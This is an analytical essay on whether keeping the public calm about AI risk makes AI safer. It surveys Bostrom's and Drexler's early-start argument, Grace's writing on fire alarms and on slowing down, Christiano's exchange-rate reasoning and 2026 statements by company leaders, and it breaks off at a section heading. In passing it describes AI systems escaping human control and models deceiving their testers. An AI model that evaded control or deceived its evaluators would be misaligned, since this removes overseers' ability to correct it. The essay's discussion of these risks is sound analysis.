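# Does reducing public alarm about AI risk make AI safer?

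## What it means to reduce alarm, and how alarm could change safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, told the public that systems like their own were becoming dangerous and development should slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips those systems run on, accused the people behind such warnings of "stirring fear across America" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Amodei accused his own industry of nearly the opposite, saying "For too long the industry lied" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

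Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from seeking their own objectives. The disasters people imagine today mostly fall into two groups, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In one, AI systems more capable than people escape human control. In the other, a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to cause the disaster, for instance by creating a disease that kills most of the world's population.

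People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether the public should be worried. Since about 2014, some have argued that it is safer to let AI advance quickly and keep the public calm. They expect safety research to be more valuable once dangerous systems are close enough to study, and they expect frightened voters to bring about bad rules, races between countries and a backlash. Others answer that fast, lightly regulated progress is the main source of the danger and that only an alarmed public will slow it. Much of the disagreement is factual and concerns how frightened people and their governments actually behave, but it also raises a question about honesty.

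### The terms of the dispute

*Alarm* here means widespread public belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, combined with a desire for somebody to do something about it. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone but doesn't want anything done about it is not alarmed in this sense, and neither is someone who opposes a data center because of its water use. The difference matters politically. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk crowds out discussion of existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Worries like Shoker's can also lead to laws, but a poll that measures only whether people are "concerned about AI" doesn't distinguish them from alarm.

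*Acceleration* means making AI capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would. A government that pays for power plants so that data centers open two years early is accelerating AI. President Trump was refusing to slow AI down when he wrote, in a post that Hong quoted, that he was "not going to stifle growth". Whether such a refusal counts as acceleration depends on what one takes to be the normal course of events. Most of the dispute is about merely letting AI advance quickly, and only some of it is about pushing AI to go faster.

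*Safety work* covers the technical research, testing, institutions and laws that lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Examples include research into why a model deceives its testers and the plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access to AI companies as employees. Safety work overlaps with ordinary development, since an AI agent that reliably does what its owner wants is both safer and easier to sell.

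A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt to developing or deploying the most capable AI. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) cites as a precedent the voluntary moratorium that biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments. Amodei proposes a milder measure, which he calls "pacing". Companies would keep training new models but take the time they need to make each one safe, with outsiders checking, and he expects that progress would still seem fast.

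A common worry about pauses is *overhang*, which is unused computing power or know-how that lets capabilities jump once a limit on development ends. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years, while chip factories keep working and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. When the cap ends, companies have four times the computing power they had when it began, and they can scale up in one jump instead of two yearly steps. Training methods that researchers invent during the cap but can't try at full size until it ends can also contribute to a jump. The size of the jump would depend partly on whether the cap also covers chip factories and whether anyone keeps buying chips they may not fully use.

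*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last ten years, long enough for accidents and elections to happen and for lawmakers to fix a bad law. A fast one might last a few months, so people would have to finish most of the safety work before it began. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry.

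### Speed and worry as separate choices

The pace of AI development and the public's worry about it can change separately. A government could slow AI through licensing rules that hardly anyone reads about, and companies could develop it quickly even if the public were terrified. Public debate tends to treat the two as one issue because people who warn about AI usually want it to slow down, while people who offer reassurance usually want it to continue.

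| | The public is calm | The public is alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances fast | The low-alarm strategy: progress continues, nobody stirs up the public, and researchers do safety work on ever more capable models | Companies deploy AI widely, and what it does frightens people into preparing |
| AI advances slowly | Experts, companies and officials quietly agree on limits | Campaigners rouse the public to demand a pause |

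The *low-alarm strategy* in the first cell relies on the *value-of-time argument*, the idea that a year of safety work close to dangerous AI is worth more than a year now, so it can make sense to give up time now to gain time later. Supporters of "fast and alarmed" can accept that argument and still reject low alarm. They count on direct experience of powerful AI to persuade people where essays have failed, which requires AI failures that frighten people but are survivable.

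Slow and alarmed is the easiest combination to observe. For example, demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on July 11, 2026 (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Slow and calm is much harder to observe because it works best out of public view, but parts of it exist. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, and a little-known federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some companies' models, as ABC News reported. Neither is a pure example of slow and calm, because the companies were also loudly warning the public in the same weeks.

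These are also the ends of two scales, speed and alarm, with many positions in between. Amodei's pacing is somewhere in the middle on speed. Nobody controls both. A company decides its own pace and what it says, a government can influence everyone's pace, and accidents do much to determine how people feel. Someone may therefore choose fast development with a calm public and get fast development with an alarmed one.

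### Ways of keeping the public calm

*Reducing alarm* means making any choice that leaves the public less worried than full candor would. This includes choices people make for other reasons. Olson, for example, alleged that Anthropic and OpenAI had obscured details of how their models process information, and attributed this to competition. Four kinds of choice fit the definition, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

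Silence means not telling the public about the dangers of AI. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covers a letter about the dangers of advanced AI that current and former employees of the two companies published in June 2024. A year later, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the governance researcher Charlotte Stix made a related complaint in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), where they called companies' internal and often private AI development a serious threat to society.

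Understatement means saying less than one believes. A researcher might privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in five but tell a journalist that AI "raises some serious challenges". That statement is true, but it misleads the journalist about how much risk the researcher sees.

Reassurance means telling people they need not worry. Vice President JD Vance said Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

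Reducing alarm by choice of audience means being frank with officials and experts and saying little to everybody else. A person familiar with the meeting told reporters that Altman met Trump privately in September 2026 and regularly talks with lawmakers of both parties. He was also warning the public at the time, so he was not using private talks to keep people calm, but somebody else could.

Objections to reducing alarm apply more strongly to some methods than to others. The objection that deceiving people is wrong applies fully to a reassurance the speaker does not believe, and to some degree to understatement. It applies to silence only where the speaker had a duty to speak, and hardly applies to an honest private briefing for a senator. Another objection is that citizens are entitled to a say in a matter that may kill them. Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology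 is used", and on that view the honest private briefing is about as bad as the comforting lie. Practical objections also vary. One person can keep quiet for years, but a company with thousands of employees probably cannot.

People who want less alarm also differ in how large they think the risk is. Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He granted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, but he regards safety as mainly an engineering problem and thinks scaring people is unnecessary. Someone who holds that view can reassure the public by saying what they believe. The low-alarm strategist thinks the danger is large but wants less alarm as a tactic, and so has to be less candid to keep the public calm.

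Huang and the strategist can use the same words, but different evidence bears on their claims. Proof that AI is dangerous would answer Huang. The strategist already accepts the danger, so only evidence about the effects of alarm would change that person's mind. Outsiders also have trouble telling which kind of person is speaking, because admitting that reassurance is a tactic makes it less effective. Self-interest complicates matters further. Nvidia makes its money from the expansion of AI, and experts quoted by ABC News suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of raising alarm to win public favor and set the terms of their own oversight. Such suspicions are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they are weak evidence about whether alarm makes AI safer.

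### The routes from alarm to safety

Public alarm affects AI risk only through what it leads people to do, and each of those actions could make AI safer or less safe.

- Laws: worried voters may press legislators to act, as Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, hopes ("Be afraid, and regulate aggressively"), and the resulting rules may be good or bad.
- Company behavior: public pressure may lead AI companies to slow down and test more, or to disclose less.
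- Funding and recruitment: alarm may draw money and people into safety work, or drive careful people out of the AI companies and leave their jobs to "other, less conscientious people", a fear that Choe reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).
- Rivalry between states: fear of AI may bring governments to agree on limits, or convince each of them that it must get there first.
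- Trust in later warnings: people may listen less after earlier warnings seem not to have come true, which is the *false-alarm effect*.
- Political division: if one party takes up the warnings the other may reject them, and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described Trump filing them alongside climate change and the Russia investigation.
- Violence: frightened people may attack AI researchers or data centers, and frightened states may threaten one another.

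### What would count as a better outcome

A better safety outcome is a lower chance of an AI catastrophe of either kind over the whole period in which AI could cause one. The whole period matters because a policy can make the next two years safer and the following ten more dangerous, as a pause might if it built up a large overhang. Both kinds of catastrophe matter because they may need different responses. For example, slowing down the most careful companies could reduce the risk of loss of control but do nothing about a hostile state with its own models.

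Most of what anyone can count, such as a new law, a hundred extra safety researchers or a year's delay, is worth having only if it lowers the risk in the end. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

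Because the routes can work against each other, an improvement through one of them doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a public warning has a 70% chance of producing a rule that cuts the risk to 8% and a 30% chance of setting off a backlash that raises it to 15%. The expected risk after the warning is 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 10.1%, slightly worse than saying nothing. If the chance of a rule is 80% and the chance of a backlash is 20%, the expected risk is 9.4%, and the warning is better than saying nothing. Nobody knows such probabilities to within ten percentage points, which partly explains why people who agree about the danger can disagree about the warning.

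Other things besides safety are also at stake. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, faster progress would have saved some of the people who die during any long delay. Those deaths matter when judging the policy as a whole, but they are not part of the safety outcome. *Overshoot*, alarm so strong that it blocks useful AI for a very long time or permanently, is harder to judge. One can see it as a large loss accepted for the sake of safety, or as a catastrophe in its own right. Someone who takes the second view will demand much better evidence before trying to frighten the public.

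## 2014 to 2022: starting early to gain time, and what the first warnings did

The idea that people should hurry toward a dangerous technology in order to be safer from it is older than the dispute about AI. The engineer Eric Drexler argued this way in the 1980s about molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines atom by atom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, rewrote Drexler's reasoning as a template for any dangerous technology, X:

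1. X is very dangerous.
2. Reducing the danger will take a period of serious preparation.
3. Serious preparation won't begin until large parts of society take the prospect of X seriously.
4. Large parts of society won't take it seriously until a big research effort to build X is under way.
5. The sooner such an effort starts, the longer it will take, because it starts from more primitive technology.
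6. So an earlier start means a longer period of serious preparation and a greater reduction in the danger.
7. So a big effort to build X should start at once.

Bostrom did not endorse this argument, but he found it interesting because it makes the size of the danger a reason to begin, when it would seem to be a reason to go slowly.

### How well the steps hold up

The appeal of starting early is more time to prepare. Suppose a big effort to develop X would take 30 years if it started in 2015, but only 20 if it started in 2030, with better computers. The early start would deliver X in 2045 instead of 2050, but society would have 30 years to prepare rather than 20.

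People on both sides of the AI dispute accept that the danger is great and that preparation takes time, but some of that preparation may not have to wait for society at large. Laws and treaties need support from voters and governments, while a handful of people can do research. The memoir *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* counts about twenty people in the South Bay, near San Francisco, who were worried about AI in 2009. In 2014, Bostrom thought the *control problem*, how to make sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they want, called mainly for foresight and theory, with little room for trial and error, because nobody can practice on such an AI beforehand. If he was right, a few good theorists could start work without anyone trying to build one. Supporters of the value-of-time argument usually believe that researchers need nearly dangerous systems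 to study.

The history of AI gives some support to the claim that people ignore a technology until somebody is trying hard to build it. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's account of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, says that people used to dismiss the subject because real AI seemed too far off. The gene-splicing moratorium of 1974 is a counterexample. It grew out of the worries of a few scientists when the field was still young and had no industry behind it.

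Drexler's argument also has a gap. Its premise is that society won't take X seriously without a big effort, but its conclusion follows only if the effort makes society take X seriously fairly soon after it starts. Suppose people pay attention only when X is five years away. In the timetable above, they would then prepare from 2040 to 2045 if the effort starts early, or from 2045 to 2050 if it starts late. They get five years either way, so starting early only brings the danger forward. It could still help if less overhang made the last stretch slower, say eight years instead of five. Bostrom thought that rapid progress in hardware made an overhang, and so a fast takeoff, more likely.

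The claim that an early effort takes longer assumes that the underlying technology improves at the same pace whatever the researchers do. But a big effort creates demand for better tools. Nvidia, for example, spends some of what it earns from AI on designing faster chips. If such demand cut the early effort from 30 years to 20, X would arrive in 2035. Society would have 20 years to prepare, the same as with the late start, but would face X 15 years sooner.

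*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, substitutes machine superintelligence for X and states a premise that Bostrom left unstated, that more time to prepare is better. The premise is hard to dispute as a general rule, but it supports an early start only if years of preparation during a big effort are worth more than the years of waiting lost. Bostrom was inclined to think that a later arrival was better because it left more time for work on the control problem and for humanity to mature.

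Even if every step were sound, the argument would not support keeping people calm. The early effort is supposed to reduce the danger by making large parts of society take it seriously. If somebody persuades the public that there is nothing to worry about, serious preparation never begins, and the plan only makes X arrive earlier. Drexler's reasoning therefore fits the "fast and alarmed" position. A low-alarm strategist who uses it has to assume that some smaller group, such as AI researchers, will prepare without the public.

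### Second-guessing and the objection from candor

Drexler's premise is that people won't prepare for a dangerous technology if they are only told about the danger, so one should create a situation that will make them react. Bostrom called this kind of reasoning *second-guessing*, which means treating other people as irrational and choosing a message or an action for the reaction it will produce, instead of putting the case to them honestly.

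A harsher example is the argument that people should welcome small and medium-sized catastrophes because, like a vaccine, they prepare the world for worse ones. Bostrom pointed out in a note that small disasters might make people so careful that they prevent the medium-sized ones, which would have taught them more. He also mentioned that societies, like immune systems, can overreact. That possibility became much more important to him later, when the public did become alarmed.

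The low-alarm strategist is second-guessing too, by playing down the danger to avoid a bad public reaction. Drexler and the strategist use the same kind of reasoning but reach opposite conclusions about whether the public should worry, because they expect different public reactions.

Such forecasts are hard to make. Bostrom compared public debate to a pinball machine, in which a message bounces around and may end up far from where the sender aimed it. He allowed that a strategist might need to predict only the near-term effects in detail, and could treat the later ones as a random walk, as likely to help as to harm. But this works only if the later effects don't tend in either direction, and one plausibly tends toward harm, because people who find out that someone has been managing them tend to trust that person less.

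Bostrom's moral objection was that when everybody tries to outwit everybody else, the gains cancel out, the effort is wasted, and it becomes harder to find out what others think or to be believed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom shared this unease in *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014). He wrote that if everyone says only what is strategically best, people can no longer see what anybody thinks is right. He called this "a nightmare scenario", and a reader commented under the post that it had surely arrived already. Haggstrom added that he often deliberately made statements that were not the best ones strategically.

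Warnings and reassurances are weaker evidence when some experts give them for tactical reasons, as an invented example shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous. A candid expert would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't. A warning from such an expert should raise the listener's estimate to 69%. Now suppose that half of all experts would give the warning whatever they believed, because they think warnings do good, and that the listener can't tell which experts these are. The same warning should then raise the estimate only to 30%. Similarly, a candid expert's reassurance should lower the estimate from 20% to about 3%, but if half of all experts would reassure people whatever they believed, it should lower it only to about 13%.

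In both cases candid experts also lose credibility, because nobody can tell which ones they are. This would harm aviation safety less than AI safety, because anyone can count plane crashes. The catastrophe that AI researchers warn about has not happened, and most people can't examine a model, so they have to rely on experts. One commenter on the forum post *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* found Sam Altman's conduct consistent with talking up the danger to win support for OpenAI, then playing it down once that served the company better. The comment doesn't prove anything about Altman's motives, but it shows how a listener who suspects tactics can discount both the warning and the reassurance, which makes it hard for a field to raise an alarm or call one off.

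### What the first warnings set off

Haggstrom thought that slower progress toward superintelligence was usually safer, yet he had joined projects that aimed to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area. He could have defended this with Drexler's argument, but instead he said that what mattered was how fast AGI advanced compared with work on the control problem. He hoped to raise the share of AI researchers who cared about control. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1,000 people are working toward AGI and 10 of them care about control, one more who cares adds 0.1% to the workforce and 10% to the number who care. Haggstrom admitted that his two papers so far contained no work on control, and that he might be deluding himself.

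Several people with far more money followed similar reasoning. DeepMind began in 2010, when few people worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had argued for years that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. In October 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book came out, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that "we are summoning the demon". Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype*, a history of the period, treats that worry as one of the causes of OpenAI's founding, and the order of events is consistent with this. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.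 The email became public years later in their lawsuit. They and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015.

Dario Amodei, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, again out of concern about safety. According to a New York Times history of the three companies, summarized in Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, the people most afraid of AI decided that they should be the ones to build it. Some of the same funders supported both AI safety and AI companies. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy as key funders of a group of organizations that included OpenAI and research centers that built no large models.

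Critics conclude that the warnings sped up what they warned about. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) calls people who warn of human extinction "some of the biggest champions of the industry". Altman made a similar claim on Twitter in 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

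This could happen because anyone arguing that AI could take over the world has to argue that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners will mainly hear that. Others will accept the danger, assume that somebody will build such an AI anyway, and want to be the ones who do. Haggstrom's arithmetic doesn't apply to these people, because while one careful researcher among a thousand hardly changes the pace, a careful company that trains the world's largest model does, and its rivals then speed up to catch it.

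It is uncertain how much the warnings sped up AI development, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept quiet. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper regardless of the warnings. Somebody would probably have trained large language models before long. Defenders of the companies also think that a later start would have made progress more sudden, because of a larger overhang of unused computing power, and that the leading companies would then have belonged to people who dismissed the risk. But prominent scientists might still have taken the risk seriously once they saw what the models could do, whoever had built them.

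The evidence is strongest on who founded the companies and why, since the founders said so at the time, and weaker on when the technology would otherwise have appeared. The effect on when companies released it may have been larger. Google had built its own chatbots but was holding them back from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, that release set off a race among OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

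These years also test Drexler's argument, though the founders hadn't started their companies to wake society up. A serious effort to build AGI was under way from 2010 and was large by the late 2010s. Some preparation followed among specialists, who set up new research centers and a technical research program. But AI didn't get widespread public attention until ChatGPT, about twelve years after DeepMind began. The research effort alone had done little to move the public, which responded once there was a product it could use.

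### Speaking to experts

During most of those years, people who worried about AI catastrophe concentrated on persuading AI researchers, funders and officials. They published their arguments openly online, and Bostrom's book sold widely. But they seldom campaigned, and few of them asked voters to demand anything.

Bostrom explained part of the reasoning to the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, a few years after the book. He had wanted to bring attention to the risk, and he now thought that enough technical people, funders and other influential people took it seriously. In his view, the field now needed to direct that concern constructively, not increase it. That meant recruiting very good researchers and keeping AI developers and safety researchers on the same side. He feared that developers would feel painted as villains, close ranks and deny any risk, so as not to hand ammunition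 to "the fear-mongers".

Others doubted that a public campaign could succeed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought an attempt to slow AI through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technologies that create jobs and cure diseases. He also expected it to make things worse, because AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites.

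Warning experts instead of the public kept public alarm low, and it had successes. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers, the median respondent seemed to put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. But this approach was also risky. Alarmed members of the public might have written to politicians, but few could have started an AI company. The researchers and investors who heard the warnings first were the people best able to build AI, and some of them did, including founders of OpenAI.

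### People in a room with smoke

The public may also seem calm because nobody wants to be the first to look worried. Yudkowsky had made this case with a 1968 experiment, and Grace (2021) examined his argument at length in an essay on fire alarms. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students fill out questionnaires in a room while smoke came in through a vent. By Yudkowsky's account, students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while students with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

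Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look panicky, so each acts calm and sees the others acting calm. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that no event would ever do this for AGI, and that people waiting for one would wait until it was too late, so they should act without it.

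Grace tentatively accepted that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious, but she didn't believe that a fire alarm overcomes this, even in a real fire. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while a real alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to leave, and then went readily. Grace thought that alarms help in modest ways, by waking people up, carrying the authority of whoever installed them, and giving a nervous person something to point to. "Have you seen GPT-3?" is easier to say than "AI scares me" because it doesn't put the speaker's own judgment at stake.

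So she expected concern to build gradually. For example, one person wonders aloud about a smell, another agrees it might be smoke, and somebody goes to look, with each step making the next less embarrassing. Concern about recombinant DNA grew roughly this way, starting with a few worried people and facing opposition from other scientists. Policies written in advance and from a distance also help, because the people writing them have no fear to hide at the time.

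Grace then questioned the premise she had accepted. The students said they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, not fire, and two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. She noticed that being the first to leave a smoky room feels much like wearing a cape in public or being the first to dance, which suggests that people dislike standing out in general and that fear has little to do with it. Groups might even judge better than individuals, who can panic over nothing. Some fears also bring no shame, and once a worry becomes associated with a political side, people on that side are embarrassed *not* to express it.

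For the dispute about alarm, the actors in the smoke experiment may matter more than the fire alarm. An expert who privately thinks AI could kill everyone but chats about it cheerfully in public plays the same role as those actors, and two of them were enough to cut reports of smoke from 75% to 10%. If the effect carries over, silence from the best-informed people leaves the public uninformed, and others also take it as evidence of safety. The experiment exposed students to harmless smoke for a few minutes, so its numbers don't transfer to a decade of argument about AI. Grace's doubts also suggest that calm could end suddenly. If people are mostly conforming, a modest number of respected people voicing alarm could shift the majority view, and the pressure to conform would then favor alarm.

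### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

A year later, Grace (2022) asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared AI would kill everyone had thought so little about stopping others from building it. She wrote that they had been willing to try to build a perfectly good, godlike AI but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a delay. She had collected reasons against slowing down, some from the blogger Scott Alexander and others from months of conversation.

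| Reason against slowing AI | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Less careful countries or companies would win the race | Racing is sensible only under some assumptions about the danger |
| Worldwide coordination is hopeless | Countries have avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement between them |
| It would betray friends who build AI | Many of them share the worry, and nobody has a right to endanger the world |
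| It would gain only a few years | Research, politics and public opinion can all change a lot in a few years |
| Nobody could convince enough people | Strangers grasp the problem easily, and convincing ten company leaders might be enough |
| A halt might last forever | Delays are normally finite, and she found this fear hard to understand |
| Regulators don't understand AI | It takes less understanding to slow an activity down than to run it well |
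| Careful people can do more good inside AI companies | Their values matter little if they switch the machines on anyway, though she would "pay a lot to be in the room" |
| Advanced AI would protect people from other dangers | She had not heard this argument recently and did not pursue it |
| Fast progress now is safer | Plausible, but it could go either way |

Much of the essay argues that restraint on technology is common. The US Food and Drug Administration kept vaccines against strep A out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all moved more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical concerns. These cases show that societies can hold back valuable technologies, but also that they sometimes hold back the wrong ones, which is what people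 who fear overshoot have in mind.

Her answer about ignorant regulators has a similar limit. Clumsy rules may well slow AI, but they may also slow safety research or fall mainly on harmless products. Anyone who wants a slowdown at a particular time and for a particular purpose needs regulators who can tell one kind of work from another.

Grace took the fear of losing a race most seriously and worked through it with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is also some chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. With a 50% chance of disaster, the average results are as follows, with A's result first:

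| | B builds | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A holds off | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A should build if B builds, since −6 is better than −10, and hold off if B holds off, since 0 is better than −1. This pattern depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone brings A an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 from holding off only if *p* is below 45%. If B is building, A gets −1 − 10*p* by joining in and −10 by holding off, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90%. Both players therefore build below 45% whatever the other does, neither builds above 90%, and in between each does best by copying the other.

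Grace stressed that the numbers are made up, and human extinction is worse than ten times a research budget. Still, the game shows how alarm could end a race or fail to. If both sides come to believe in the danger, they can move from the range where they race regardless to one where a mutual halt would hold. If only one side believes in it, that side may build anyway because it expects the other to. Altman's email to Musk fits this second pattern. He thought the danger was enormous and that others would go ahead, so he proposed to go first.

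In a more detailed model, Grace let the players divide their effort between safety and speed. She assumed that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, that the rival is putting everything into speed, and that the rival's values are somewhat worse, all of which seem to favor racing. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit spilled over to the rival, the likely winner, and made it much safer. Other assumptions gave different answers, and she claimed only that the case for racing was far from obvious.

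Grace left open whether faster progress could itself be safer, but listed three ways it might be. If developers use each advance as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead and easier for everybody to see what AI can do. If only so much slowing down is possible, the value-of-time argument is a reason to save it for later, a trade-off that others began to quantify in 2023. And if something else sets the long-run pace, such as the money available for hardware, pushing ahead now means slower progress afterward and more time with AI that people can learn from but that is not yet catastrophic.

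The last of these is close to Drexler's idea that an early start makes for a long approach, but Drexler needed large parts of society to become worried during the approach. In the version Grace recorded, researchers learn from the systems as they appear, and it hardly matters whether the public is worried. This change allowed people to argue for speed while also wanting to keep the public calm. Grace herself expected that public opinion could change quickly if the evidence did, as opinion had in February 2020, when Covid was spreading. Her essay came out on December 22, 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT.

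## 2023: is it worth giving up time now for time later?

In December 2022, Grace noted that if the world can slow AI only by a limited amount, it may be wiser to save that slowing for later. In February 2023, the London alignment company Conjecture published *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. The post argued that for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI, speeding up public progress toward AGI is "obviously bad". Conjecture addressed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in particular because he had publicly made concrete arguments for the other side. In comments under the post that month, Christiano quantified the trade-off between time now and time later.

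Christiano also had a personal stake in the question, because he had helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF makes chatbots better behaved and easier to sell.

### Christiano's exchange rate

In Christiano's account, AI advances because researchers find better methods, companies spend more, factories make faster chips, people train for the field and developers build products. A new method speeds up only some of these. Finding next year's method today therefore brings dangerous AI less than a year closer, because the field has used up an easy discovery and still has to wait for the chips, money and people. Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the whole timetable forward by about half a year.

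Suppose AI would pass some milestone in January 2026 and become dangerous in January 2034. A burst of research moves the milestone to January 2025, and dangerous AI then arrives in July 2033. The world has one year less before the milestone, but eight and a half years instead of eight between the milestone and dangerous AI.

Christiano thought time later was worth much more than time now, because safety researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and because people invest more in safety and adapt in other ways as the risk becomes immediate. He judged most of the safety community's work to be at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he said the average difference might be smaller.

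The trade fits in one line. Let *a* be the number of years by which somebody speeds AI up now, *g* the number of years that come back later because progress is slower, and *w* the worth of one of those later years, measured in present years. Then:

net gain = *g* × *w* − *a*

| Years lost now (*a*) | Years regained later (*g*) | Worth of a later year (*w*) | Net gain in present years |
|---|---|---|---|
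| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.8 |

The top row is Christiano's break-even example. The other rows show how much the answer depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. If giving up a year now gains only a tenth of a year later, speeding up is worthwhile only if a later year is worth more than ten present ones.

Four years is probably an overestimate of the gain, even if the tenfold figure is right, because that figure applies to work close to the catastrophe and the regained half year may be spread over the whole stretch. If time in the last quarter of the stretch is worth ten times as much as time now, and the rest is worth the same as now, *w* averages 3.25 and the net gain is about 0.6 years.

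Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably done more good than harm until about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, and more harm than good since, so he did not conclude that people should speed AI up. He wrote that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower, because the field would already have made the easy gains, and the world would have had longer to respond. Conjecture agreed that faster progress had become harmful but dated the change a little earlier, to about GPT-2, so the two sides differed mainly over how much harm a given speedup does.

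He thought it "fairly likely" that he would later call this verdict wrong, because really good safety work might begin only once researchers had systems in which they could study the danger. In that case the time lost in 2023 mattered little, though it could matter a lot if catastrophic AI was very near.

Christiano also separated deliberate acceleration from the side effects of safety research, which he considered small. In his rough model, 1% to 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety. If they ignore side effects, they speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. Speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Multiplying these figures puts the harm from side effects at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. He thought many colleagues would say safety researchers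 speed up capabilities as much as they would by working on them directly, or even ten times as much. At ten times, the side effects would cancel the benefit or outweigh it.

He judged the companies the same way. He thought OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety on balance, despite the altruistic reasons it gave for moving fast. Anthropic came out ahead in his estimate because it had much less effect on the pace and a more credible claim to be safer than its rivals, though he felt "significant unease" and would not have joined such a plan himself. The first reason has since weakened, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top score on the research institute Epoch AI's capability index when it was released in June 2026.

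### OpenAI's case for short timelines

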